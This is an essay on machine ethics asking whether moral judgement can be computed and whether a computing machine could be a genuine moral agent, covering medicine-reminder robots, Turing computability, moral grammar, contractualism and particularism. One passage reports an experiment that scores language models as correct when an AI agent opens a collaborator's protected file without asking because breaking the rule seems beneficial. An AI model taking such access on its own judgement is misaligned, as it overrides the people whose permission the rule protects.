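# Can moral cognition be computed, and would a machine that computes it be a genuine moral agent?

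## What it would mean for moral cognition to be computable and authentic

Moral cognition is the mental work of noticing what matters morally in a situation, judging it and choosing what to do. Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, study whether a machine could also do this work. They disagree about whether moral cognition is computable, meaning that some step-by-step procedure could do everything it involves. They also disagree about whether a machine that ran such a procedure would have authentic moral cognition, meaning cognition of its own, or would only reproduce the outward results. If the cognition were its own, the machine might also be a moral agent, an entity that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Some writers call any machine with built-in moral decision procedures an "artificial moral agent",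 but this usage doesn't settle whether the machine's moral cognition is authentic.

### A patient who refuses her medicine

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a humanoid robot called Nao to remind patients to take their medicine, and described the work in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*. When a patient refuses, the robot has to balance three duties: securing the benefit of the medicine, preventing the harm of going without it, and respecting the decision of a patient whom the designers assume to be adult and competent. A doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm missing it could cause, the greatest good it could do, and how long it would take for the harm to occur and for the good to be lost. From these inputs the robot calculates how far each possible act would satisfy or violate each duty, and the results change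 over time. It reminds the patient when its rule ranks reminding above not reminding. It e-mails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

The Andersons did not write the rule themselves but had a learning program derive it from cases on which ethicists agree. The resulting principle is to challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. There were only eighteen possible cases. The program was trained on four, and the principle gave the ethicists' answer in the other fourteen. Slides by the Andersons on the site of Internet2 (2017), an American research-network consortium, extend the scheme to seven duties and six actions. In the slides, "refused medication" is an input like "low battery", and every action has a score on every duty. In one example, warning the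 patient lowers the score for respect for autonomy by one point, and notifying an overseer lowers it by two.

A machine can compute a moral verdict once somebody has put the case into numbers, but putting it into numbers also takes moral cognition. Here the doctor and the programmers did that part. On a real ward, the patient may be fasting, or she may correctly believe that the nurse mixed up two boxes, and the five figures include neither fact.

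The fuller task is to judge correctly every refusal that patients might present, and there may be no algorithm that does this. If there is one, it may still run too slowly to help a patient who needs an answer within minutes. Even a quick and correct answer might not be the machine's own judgement, since the Andersons chose the duties, ethicists supplied the verdicts and a doctor estimated the harms.

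A machine that makes moral decisions also affects the people around it, whether or not it is a genuine moral agent. If the robot holds back its e-mail and the patient collapses, there may be a responsibility gap, in which a machine has caused harm and no person seems fairly to blame. A nurse who accepts the robot's verdict without understanding the reasons for it is practising moral deference, and her own judgement may worsen over time. Patients and relatives may also care who decides, and could resist a robot even when it is right about the medicine. In four experiments with 2,150 participants, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues gave people stories in which a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to forcibly medicate an unwilling patient. People accepted the forced medication more readily from the human nurse.

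### Algorithms and their limits

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that one can follow step by step without insight. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing made this idea precise with an imaginary device, the Turing machine. Its head moves along an unlimited tape of squares, reading one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which internal state the machine enters next. Given enough time, a Turing machine can carry out any algorithm that an ordinary computer can. A task is computable if some Turing machine can carry it out.

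A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly; Turing's example was whether a given program will ever halt. A single question cannot be undecidable, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Any finite list of questions is also computable, because a program can look up the answers in a table. The Andersons' eighteen cases were therefore computable whatever ethics is like, and the dispute about computability matters only for the open-ended range of situations that a moral agent may meet.

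Some tasks are computable in principle but not in practice. Computer scientists measure a task's difficulty in steps rather than seconds, because a faster machine doesn't change the number of steps. They call a task tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as *n*² or *n*³. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates the difference between tractable and intractable tasks with a salad bar. Picking every ingredient that tastes good by itself takes one check per ingredient. But two good ingredients can taste horrible together, so a diner who wants the best combination and has no shortcut must compare all 2ⁿ − 1 possible salads. With thirty ingredients and one salad per second, that takes about 34 years. A care robot faces the same kind of problem when it plans its round from thirty possible errands and the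 worth of each depends on which others it runs. Stenseke argues that most of the problems that ethical theories pose are subject to limits of this kind.

Stenseke separates a problem from the ways of solving it by using three levels from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. The top level states the problem, which here is to choose "accept", "remind" or "notify" given a description of the refusal. The middle level is the algorithm. The Andersons' robot checks duty scores against a rule, but a table of answers or a neural network trained on past refusals might produce the same verdicts. The bottom level is the physical implementation, which is a processor in the robot and neurons in a nurse.

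A claim about one level commits the person making it to claims about the next. Anyone who says that nurses solve a certain problem by computation must accept that some algorithm solves it, and a proof that the problem is undecidable would refute the claim. Ethical theories are hard to place at a single level, because "maximise happiness" both states what is right and suggests how to find it. Stenseke therefore derives separate problems from each theory, so that one can ask how hard it is to do what utilitarianism requires without asking whether utilitarianism is true. The results apply to the theories, and they apply to human moral cognition only to the extent that people actually make moral judgments by solving those problems.

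Marr's levels also help clarify the dispute over authenticity, because two systems may solve the same problem with different algorithms or physical implementations. Someone who cares only about results can stop at the level of the problem, while someone who asks whether the machine judged for the right reasons has to look at its algorithm. For those who think only a living brain can feel anything, the implementation matters too.

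### Four senses of "authentic"

In the least demanding sense, a machine's moral cognition is authentic if it handles moral situations as well as a capable person does. The philosopher James Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, proposed testing for this by comparing a robot's decisions with human ones and, better still, by asking the robot to justify its decisions. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes a similar test for large language models because nobody has direct access to their internal states. To pass, a model's answers would have to stay within the range of ethically defensible human responses. The paper grants that the models only simulate moral behaviour, so passing would not amount to authenticity in any fuller sense.

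A stricter sense requires a grasp of moral reasons. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance, or producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. The difference matters most where nobody can check every answer in advance, as in the allocation of organ transplants, an example from a University of Alabama at Birmingham report. Philosophers of responsibility use a related notion, reasons-responsiveness, for the capacity to recognise reasons and adjust one's conduct to them across varied situations.

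A system can score well on tests of moral ability without this grasp of reasons. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) cites work from 2022 in which Albrecht and colleagues found language models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets. The researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. Those models are long out of date, and the finding is not evidence about current ones.

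The third sense requires felt experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. Pain feels like something, and a being to which nothing has ever mattered may be unable to understand why hurting a patient is wrong. Moor answers that a computer plays chess without consciousness, and that a robot likewise needs only the right information and an acceptable way of processing it to make moral judgements. The Andersons think that a machine could perceive human emotions and account for them in its calculations without having any. Both replies work well if moral judgement resembles chess, where only making the right moves matters, but people who think experience is necessary deny that resemblance.

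In the remaining sense, moral cognition is authentic if the values behind it are the agent's own. Sanz (2020), in *ETHICA EX MACHINA*, takes this idea from the philosopher Christine Korsgaard. A squirrel presumably feels pain and wants food, but it does not ask whether its wants are good. Humans have desires about their desires, and they decide which to act on by a practical identity, a conception of themselves as, for example, a parent or a citizen. Sanz suggests that a program that monitors itself and other programs could supply the necessary self-reflection without consciousness. The suggestion is underdeveloped, because a routine that restarts a frozen computer also monitors other programs, and nobody thinks it endorses anything.

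These examples show that none of the four senses guarantees the others. The squirrel has experience but no values that it has examined. Sanz lists "gangster" among the possible practical identities, and a committed gangster has values of his own but ignores moral reasons that any bystander can see. Korsgaard would reply that such an identity cannot survive full reflection. The Andersons' robot can cite a principle for what it does, but the principle came from its designers' examples.

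Much of the literature conflates the senses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a strong sense of moral competence that requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and finds that current language models lack it. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that such models neither own their outputs as commitments nor let reasons guide them. These objections are separate, and a future machine might overcome one but not the other.

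### Kinds of ethical machine and ways to build them

In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, and much of the field still uses his distinction. An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has fixed responses that its designers chose for ethical reasons, such as a cockpit alarm that sounds when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information in a variety of situations and works out what to do when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics and not merely according to ethics. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. A normal adult human is the standard example.

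Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit ethical agents and to leave open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent. The Andersons claimed in 2007 that their elder-care program already met the definition of an explicit agent, minimally and in a narrow domain. That same year, Moor still called explicit ethical robots futuristic. The disagreement seems to depend on how much variety "a variety of situations" requires, and Moor himself allowed that the line between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to the whole hierarchy, arguing that the supposedly weaker ethical agents are not agents at all, so a watch or an alarm is not a first step towards a person.

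A robot's high place on the ladder does not settle who should decide. Moor points out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* that a person could justifiably want to choose her next meal herself, even if a robot might be competent to choose it for her. The patient could likewise justifiably want to make the decisions about her medicine herself.

Engineers can put ethics into a machine in three ways, according to a division that Stenseke credits to Allen and colleagues (2005). In top-down design they start from a principle and program the machine to apply it. Jeremy, an early program that Sanz describes and that takes its name from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, worked in this way. For each action it multiplied the intensity of each affected person's pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability, added up the products, and recommended the action with the highest total:

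total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples. Marcello Guarini proposed in 2006 to train neural networks on settled cases so that they would recognise acceptable decisions in similar ones. Hybrid design combines top-down and bottom-up methods, as the Andersons did when they fixed the duties in advance and let a program learn how to rank them. The choice of design affects what reasons a machine can give for its verdicts. A top-down system can cite its principle, though someone else chose it. A trained network may reach good verdicts through features of the examples that have nothing to do with morality.

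Philosophers hold four views on this question, and some of them overlap. For example, one can think moral judgement is computable and still doubt that a computer's moral judgements would be authentic. Moral functionalists hold that moral cognition is computation, so any system whose states play the right causal roles has it, whatever the system is made of. Their most direct opponents argue that no algorithm can produce moral judgement, however fast the machine that runs it. Other philosophers maintain that a machine without conscious experience only imitates morality, even if all its verdicts are correct. A fourth group holds that whether an entity is a moral agent depends on its conduct or its place in social practice, not on its inner life. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defend one form of this view.

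## The case that moral cognition is computation

Moral functionalists usually argue in four steps:

1. Cognition is computation.
2. Moral cognition is a kind of cognition.
3. Whatever a brain computes, a system of some other material could compute too.
4. Therefore a machine could have moral cognition.

The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject a premise or show that the conclusion is irrelevant. Philosophers who believe that no algorithm can produce moral judgement reject the claim that cognition is computation, at least for morality. They can accept that the brain computes where a thrown ball will land and still deny that it computes whether to keep a promise. Those who think morality requires conscious experience tend to reject the claim that moral cognition is just another kind of cognition, because they think it also includes feeling.

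A Turing machine is defined by its table of rules, whatever it is made of, so anyone who thinks the brain's moral work is purely computational has little reason to deny that silicon could do it. Opponents who say that only living tissue can do this work are really denying that cognition is only computation. Philosophers who hold that moral agency depends on conduct or social practice can accept every step of the argument and still deny that facts about a machine's cognition settle whether it is a moral agent.

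The conclusion concerns what is possible in principle and doesn't imply that any existing machine has moral cognition.

### The search for an essential biological ingredient

Davenport (2014), in *Moral Mechanisms*, frames the argument as a dilemma. If the mind is computational, engineers could in principle build an agent comparable to a human. Either this agent can be moral, in which case morality isn't exclusively human, or some feature of human biology is essential to morality, in which case computationalism is false. Davenport considers several candidates for such a feature and rejects them all.

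On Davenport's account, an agent maintains a model of its surroundings, uses it to simulate what would happen if it acted in different ways, and chooses the action most likely to achieve its goals. The model's states mean something to the agent to the extent that they let it predict correctly. A moral agent also predicts what each option would do to others and compares the results according to its values. Davenport thinks morality requires no special faculty, because any intelligent agent that lives among others already needs to predict their behaviour. An agent that learned from experience that cooperation benefits it would have the beginnings of moral agency.

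Pain is one candidate for the essential ingredient. It drives people to remove the cause of an injury and to avoid it in future. People born unable to feel pain often break bones without noticing, and those who reach adulthood do so only with very close support from their families. Davenport infers that any sophisticated agent needs a mechanism that serves the same function as pain, but that the mechanism could be artificial. A robot might seek out the sunlight that charges its batteries without feeling cold or hungry. He treats emotions as shortcuts that reasoning can overrule, and notes that they often lead to immoral behaviour. On consciousness, he argues that nobody can fully know another's mental state, so people should give dogs, robots and aliens the benefit of the doubt that they already give one another.

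These arguments are less persuasive to someone who thinks that pain teaches people something about morality as well as protecting their bodies. A damage signal may stop a robot from breaking its own arm, but it may not help the robot understand why it is wrong to break a patient's arm. The appeal to the benefit of the doubt gives people a reason to treat a robot in a certain way, but it isn't evidence that the robot has moral cognition. Davenport also sets a low bar for moral agency, which he grants to anything that considers how its actions will affect others. He suspects that a guard dog qualifies. An opponent who expects more of a moral agent could accept nearly everything he says about robots.

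He has a better reply to the objection that a robot only follows its program, so that the programmer is the real agent. He argues that engineers design the robot's hardware and learning mechanism but can't foresee the rules it acquires from its encounters with the world. A child similarly gets its body and its capacity to learn from its parents, and then parents, schools and religious institutions shape its values. If the child's values can still become its own, a robot isn't disqualified just because its values came from elsewhere. The comparison leaves open whether the robot could examine those values and reject some of them, as Korsgaard's account of agency requires.

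### Learning moral patterns from behaviour

Howard and Muntean (2017), in *Artificial Moral Cognition*, propose a machine that would acquire its morality mainly by learning. They call their view "moral dispositional functionalism". A disposition is a stable tendency to respond to certain situations in certain ways. An honest person, for example, tends to tell the truth even when a lie would be convenient, and doesn't need a list of rules to do so. On a functionalist view, a machine whose tendencies played the same role would also be honest.

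Most earlier designs, including the Andersons' medicine robot, assess one action at a time. Howard and Muntean instead model the agent, and they want it to develop traits as people should according to virtue ethics, the tradition that makes character central to morality. Their artificial autonomous moral agent takes in data about how people have behaved and sorts the behaviour by the moral patterns it finds. It uses neural networks and evolutionary computation, in which a program generates many variants of a solution, keeps the more successful ones and varies them again. The design suits moral particularism, the view that a feature which counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, so no fixed list of principles covers every case.

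In a small demonstration, Howard and Muntean applied the model to an example derived from Garrett Hardin's lifeboat metaphor, in which people in a boat with limited room must decide what to do about the swimmers around it. They also briefly considered extending the model to NEAT, a method that evolves a network's structure as well as the strength of its connections. They claim "a certain level of autonomy and complexity" for the model. The example illustrates how a program could learn moral patterns without a programmer writing the rules, but, as with the medicine robot, somebody had already turned the situation into data.

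People in lifeboats may act from fear or prejudice, and a machine that learns only from their behaviour has no independent way to distinguish these patterns from good ones. Howard and Muntean's approach therefore gives some support to the claim that moral dispositions are computable, but much less to the claim that a machine with such dispositions would understand moral reasons.

### A grammar of moral judgement

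The legal scholar John Mikhail has given the most explicit computational account of how people make moral judgements. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, starts from an analogy with language. A speaker of English can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, even if she has never heard it before and can't state the rule it breaks. According to the linguist Noam Chomsky, she can do this because her mind contains a grammar, a set of rules that she applies unconsciously. People also make confident moral judgements about new situations, often without being able to explain why. Mikhail concludes that the mind contains a moral grammar as well. *Reviving Rawls Linguistic Analogy* traces the comparison to the philosopher John Rawls and its logic to Chomsky, and asks whether a universal moral grammar allows each child to build a particular moral grammar, much as children learn different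 languages.

In slides for a talk at the University of Pennsylvania, Mikhail (2017) described moral judgement as computational, unconscious, innate and inaccessible to introspection. He follows Marr in starting with the problem the mind solves before asking how neurons solve it.

Two well-known cases show how the grammar works. In the bystander case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to throw a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people think it is permissible to throw the switch but wrong to throw the man off the bridge. Both actions kill one person and save five, so the number of lives can't explain the difference.

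On Mikhail's account, the mind first turns each story into a structured description. It puts the events in order, works out what causes what, marks the effects as good or bad, and infers what the agent is trying to do. Theorists draw the result as an act tree. The trunk runs from the agent's first movement, through the means, to the goal, and the side effects branch off it. In simplified form, the two trees are:

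**Bystander:** throw the switch → turn the trolley → save the five
Side branch: turn the trolley → trolley hits the man → the man dies

**Footbridge:** throw the man → trolley hits the man → trolley stops → save the five
Side branch: trolley hits the man → the man dies

The grammar then applies two rules familiar from law and moral philosophy. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids purposely or knowingly causing harmful contact with another person without their consent. The principle of double effect makes an exception if four conditions hold: the act isn't wrong in itself, the agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones, the good effects outweigh the bad, and no morally better option is available.

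The bystander knows that the trolley will hit the man on the side track, so the prohibition applies. But throwing a switch isn't wrong in itself, and the bystander's plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. Five lives outweigh one, and no better option is available. All four conditions hold, so the verdict is "permissible".

In the footbridge case, five lives also outweigh one, but throwing the man is already a battery, which is wrong in itself, and the agent intends the trolley to hit him as a means of saving the five. The exception therefore doesn't apply, and the verdict is "forbidden".

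The man's death is on a side branch in both trees. If he survived the collision in the footbridge case, the five would still be safe. A rule against intending someone's death would therefore not distinguish the cases, but a rule against battery does. The same procedure is supposed to work for an indefinitely large class of cases, including ones its author never considered, which makes the proposal more interesting than a table of trolley verdicts.

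### Evidence for the grammar and challenges to it

Mikhail draws on evidence from psychology, linguistics, anthropology and neuroscience. Children of three or four, for example, already use a person's intention to distinguish two acts with the same result. He does not call any of this evidence conclusive, but claims it gives "at least modest support" for an innate moral faculty. Later work has confirmed that people's judgements are sensitive to several of the distinctions he uses. Both Russian and English speakers judge harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, and harm by action to be worse than harm by omission, although Russian speakers more often choose answers near the middle of the scale.

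In a variant called the loop case, the side track curves back towards the five, so turning the trolley saves them only if it hits the man and stops. The battery is now a means, as on the footbridge, but many people still find it acceptable to turn the trolley. The means principle may therefore be one influence among several rather than a rule that settles the verdict. Pourabdolrahim Seresht Ardebili's dissertation compares the switch and loop cases across cultures to examine whether double effect is a universal principle. It also reports that people agree with one another more in some cultures than in others.

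Much of the criticism concerns innateness. Mikhail's "poverty of the moral stimulus" argument is that children know more about morality than their experience could have taught them, so some of that knowledge must be inborn. If critics are right that children could learn the distinctions from the people around them, the grammar might be neither universal nor innate. Computationalists could accept this and keep most of their view, because a learned grammar would still be a set of rules that the mind applies, and a machine could learn it too.

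A rival theory from the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues puts more weight on emotion. They argue that moral intuitions come from an interaction between social and emotional responses inherited from our primate ancestors and a general capacity for abstract reasoning. On this account, the thought of pushing a man may trigger a stronger alarm than the thought of throwing a switch. A defender of the grammar can answer that the brain must represent the act as a push that harms somebody before it can react with alarm. This reply shows that emotion needs some prior analysis of the situation, but not that the analysis contains Mikhail's legal rules.

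The trees also depend on a step that the rules don't explain. *Can We Understand Moral Thinking?* (2018) objects that researchers were trying to understand moral thinking without understanding thinking in general. Somebody who hears the footbridge story has to turn a string of words into a representation of people, a bridge and a trolley before any moral rule can apply. Language models can now respond sensibly to such stories, so machines can evidently get from words to verdicts, but this doesn't show whether people's minds construct act trees on the way. Levine, Leslie and Mikhail (2018), in *The Mental Representation of Human Action*, recommend act trees as a tool for theorists to set out their claims about mental representations. The tool could be useful even if no brain contains anything like a tree.

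### Moral judgement as imagined bargaining

Mikhail's rules do little to explain why people should have them, or when people make exceptions. Levine, Chater and colleagues propose a broader theory in *Resource-rational contractualism*. Contractualism is the view that right conduct is what the people concerned would agree to under suitable conditions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate, but people rarely have time for this. According to the theory, they instead use methods that take less time and effort and usually give similar results.

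To say what ideal bargainers would agree to, Levine and colleagues borrow a solution from the mathematician John Nash, which selects the division that maximises the product of everyone's gains. Suppose that two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first person receives *x* tokens, the product of their gains is

*x* × 2(10 − *x*)

This is largest when *x* = 5, so each person receives five tokens, and the first gains $5 and the second $10. Giving all ten to the second person would raise the total from $15 to $20, but the first person would get nothing and have no reason to agree. Contractualism therefore differs here from utilitarianism, which favours the larger total.

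People can reduce the effort of bargaining by imagining the negotiation instead of holding it, or by reusing the result of an earlier one. They can also agree on something more general than the case at hand, such as how much weight to give each other's welfare, or a simple rule like "no parking after 8 p.m." On this theory, adding up welfare and following rules are both shortcuts to an agreement. The theory predicts that people will be more willing to drop a rule and think harder when a situation is unusual or the stakes are high.

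Experiments have supported some of these predictions. In a study that Levine and colleagues describe, participants considered a person who could earn a large sum by painting the house of a neighbour who could not be reached blue. A strict property rule would forbid this whatever the sum, while a welfare calculation would look at the total benefit. A model of imagined bargaining fitted the participants' judgements better than either approach. They tended to accept the deal if the neighbour's share was large enough that she would probably have agreed. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource Rational Moral Judgment*, varied the stakes in two dilemmas and found that people relied less on a general rule as the stakes rose. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, have begun to develop the idea into a probabilistic model.

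Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, adapt the theory to machines. They would have a system choose the method *m* that maximises

E[ ∏ Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − C(*m*, *x*ₘ) ]

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement that the method produces, Δ*u*ᵢ is how much person *i* gains from it compared with no cooperation, and ∏ multiplies these gains together. C measures the resources the method uses, including computation and the effort of asking people what they want. E is the expected value, used because people's preferences are uncertain. Simulating a negotiation is worthwhile when it improves the expected outcome by more than C.

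A technical weakness of the formula is that its results depend on the units in which each person's gains are measured. Nash's solution doesn't have this problem, because doubling all the numbers for one person doubles every product and leaves the best option unchanged. Once the formula subtracts a penalty for computation, the same doubling makes methods that need more computation look more worthwhile, although nothing about the situation has changed. A designer would need to justify a common scale for people's welfare and computation. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way of making their framework precise.

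They also tested four language models on 240 cases in which an AI agent must decide, for example, whether to open the protected file of a research collaborator who can't be reached. In the easy half of the cases, following the rule and imagining a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone concerned. Models prompted to follow rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. When prompted to simulate bargaining, they were almost always correct but produced the most text. When prompted to choose a method based on the stakes and how unusual the case was, they achieved high accuracy with less text.

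The researchers counted a model's answer as "correct" if it agreed with the one they had written. For the hard cases, they had derived their answers from the contractualist ideal. The experiment shows that the models could carry out a contractualist procedure and that this procedure can save effort. It couldn't have shown that contractualism is right, because an answer that departed from it on a hard case would have counted as an error.

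Resource-rational contractualism has acknowledged gaps as a theory of human judgement. Many people condemn acts that have no victim and feel duties to their children that don't seem to come from any bargain. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that Levine and Chater's group underestimate the gaps, since people also make moral judgements about animals and people not yet born, neither of whom can negotiate. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) disputes that computing capacity alone determines which method people use. Levine, Chater and colleagues use the criticisms to revise the theory in their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*.

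A computationalist need not back any particular model. If people's moral judgements turned out to approximate what would maximize overall welfare, rather than what an ideal bargain would produce, they could be just as computational. But the partial success of several models is only indirect evidence that all moral cognition is computation. Each model covers a limited range of cases, and researchers chose most of those cases because the relevant features were easy to specify.

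### Predicting moral judgements and correcting them

Even a perfect model of human judgement might describe what people think is right without showing whether they are correct. Suppose a worker accepts a miserable wage because she has no better option. Nash's bargaining solution predicts that the stronger party will get the better deal. Some people think any deal is acceptable if both sides consent, while many others think the employer is exploiting her. A model could predict exactly how many people hold each opinion without giving anyone a reason to prefer either.

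*Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include the Andersons and Mikhail, describes a similar conflict over driverless cars. A German commission prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom a car should save, but surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. A car that followed an accurate model of public opinion would therefore do what the commission prohibits. Awad and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe about morality, from normative ethics, the study of what is actually right and wrong. They want to express both as algorithms and use each to correct the other.

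Their method is a version of reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises one or the other until they fit. In the computational version, researchers write the principles as logic, mathematics or code, and collect the judgements from representative samples of experts and the public. They run the principles on test cases, measure where the results conflict with the judgements, and change whichever seems less defensible. They repeat the procedure because new cases may reveal new conflicts.

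Awad and colleagues give the example of kidney transplants. A program could match donors to patients so that as many patients as possible receive a kidney, but several sets of matches may reach that maximum while saving different people. Suppose the designers break ties in favour of patients in better general health, then find in testing that this rule disadvantages poorer patients, who are more likely to have other illnesses because of their poverty. The designers now have a reason to change the rule, even if it matched most people's first reaction. They might also ask what people would think if they were better informed, for example about how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves.

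A functionalist can use this procedure to answer the objection. A juror who weighs the evidence and reaches an unjust verdict has still made a moral judgement, and a machine could likewise have moral cognition while making moral mistakes. People also correct their mistakes by thinking about principles, cases and facts, and if that thinking is computation, a machine could do it too. On the functionalist's own view, predicting verdicts isn't enough for moral cognition. A table of past answers might predict what a nurse will say about a thousand refusals, but its entries don't play the roles that her beliefs and concerns play in her thinking.

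This reply is better than the one Davenport could give. He suggests judging an act by whether it fits the group's moral norms, which nearly removes the gap between what people accept and what is right. But he also admires the suffragettes and Martin Luther King, and says that persuading a group to change its norms may be the highest form of moral behaviour. If fitting the group's norms were enough, reformers would be acting wrongly until they succeeded. Davenport needs some way to criticise a norm everyone around him accepts, and reflective equilibrium at least offers one.

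The reply separates whether a machine has moral cognition from whether its verdicts are true. But the claim that cognition is computation must then cover revising principles as well as applying them. In the procedure that Awad and colleagues describe, software can find a conflict between a principle and a judgement, but people decide through "collective reflection" which of the two to give up. Philosophers who think that morality can't be reduced to rules would say that no algorithm exists for making this decision.

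## The case that no algorithm can carry moral judgement

Two arguments suggest that moral judgement cannot be computed. According to the argument from uncodifiability, no set of rules can capture what a good moral judge knows. The argument from undecidability relies on Turing's proof that no algorithm can answer certain classes of questions. Refuting one of these arguments doesn't refute the other.

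### What a kind person notices

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) gives the best-known version of the argument from uncodifiability. McDowell, a philosopher who draws on Aristotle, starts with kindness. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and what she notices is her reason for acting. Kindness takes more than a tendency to spare people's feelings, because sometimes one person has a right to something that will upset another. A kind person has to recognise when the right matters more than the upset, so she must also be fair. McDowell extends this reasoning to all the virtues and concludes that they are a single ability, similar to perception, to recognise what situations require.

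If anyone could write this ability down, each good decision would be a deduction from a general principle and the facts of the case. McDowell finds it implausible that any adult's moral outlook could fit this model. However carefully a person drew up her code, she would meet cases where applying it mechanically struck her as wrong. She need not have changed her mind, because the code never fully captured what she thought.

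In one of McDowell's examples, a person misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble. Her concern for her friends and her knowledge that this friend needs comfort explain what she does. But she may have other concerns that evening, such as a promise to the host. Her choice is a good one because she sees her friend's trouble as the salient fact. McDowell denies that anyone could rank all such concerns in advance for every situation.

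He also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. When a courageous person sees that she must stand her ground, she doesn't see the danger as any reason to run away, even an outweighed one. The slides on the Andersons' medicine robot describe a scheme that scores every action on every duty, which leaves no obvious place for a consideration that doesn't count as a reason at all in some situations.

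McDowell uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that consistent judgement requires a hidden rule, even if the person following it can't state it. A pupil learns to add two and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, but then continues with 1004 and 1008. His answers up to 1000 fit the correct rule, but no finite stretch of behaviour can prove that a particular rule is guiding someone. Assuming a hidden rule therefore doesn't justify people's confidence that most pupils will write 1002. McDowell thinks this confidence rests on a shared human life, in which people find the same things similar, funny or outrageous. If even arithmetic depends on this background, moral judgement can be rational without a formula.

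### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, defends the more radical view that morality needs neither absolute nor contributory principles. Under an absolute principle, every act of a certain type, such as breaking a promise, is wrong whatever else is true of it. Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but the act may still be right overall. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, built his theory on contributory principles.

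His main premise, which he calls the holism of reasons, is the particularist idea that a feature that is a reason for something in one case can be a reason against it, or no reason at all, in another. This happens outside morality too. The fact that something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for somebody who knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

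The patient who refuses her medicine illustrates the moral version. Her refusal normally counts against giving her the medicine. But suppose she has a recurring mental illness, and refusing medicine is the first sign of a relapse. While she was well, she signed a statement asking the staff to treat her if this happened. Her refusal may now count in favour of treating her. If she says "no" while playing a patient in a training exercise, her words count neither way. A program that subtracts two points whenever a patient refuses will treat all three cases alike.

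A defender of principles can add an exception. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of replacing "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". The medical rule could become "a refusal counts against treatment unless the patient has asked the staff to override it". But her family may have pressured her into signing the statement, or she may have withdrawn it last week, and each possibility requires another clause.

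Dancy treats promises the same way. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral or somebody extracted the promise by force. The absence of force allows the promise to be a reason, but isn't itself a reason to keep it. Dancy argues that even if somebody completed the list of exceptions, it would guarantee that the case contains a reason, and people can recognise reasons without such guarantees.

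Another response is to look for a deeper feature that always counts the same way. This might be the patient's own considered wishes, which favour respecting her refusal in the ordinary case and overriding it in the relapse. Some followers of Ross hold that all variable reasons derive from a core of invariable ones, and others find this core in the virtues. Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that its being considerate is no reason to do it. It is harder to think of a case in which an animal's suffering doesn't count at all against causing it. Dancy can accept a few invariable reasons like this one, because he claims only that moral thought doesn't depend on them.

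### Why a missing code doesn't mean a missing algorithm

If McDowell and Dancy are right, designers can't build a good moral agent by writing down principles for it to apply. This is a serious problem for top-down design, but it doesn't follow that no algorithm could produce moral judgement.

The patient's refusal shows why. Let *r* be 1 if she refuses and 0 if she doesn't, and let *s* be 1 if she has signed a valid statement and 0 if she hasn't. The refusal's contribution to the case for treating her could then be

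*r* × (2*s* − 1)

This is −1 if she refuses without having signed a statement and +1 if she refuses after signing one. The same feature changes from negative to positive, and a computer can calculate the result in a few steps. Holism rules out giving each feature a fixed weight, but it is compatible with computation. A neural network can combine thousands of features in this way without anyone having written a moral rule. Its instructions are to multiply and add numbers, and none of them refers to patients or promises.

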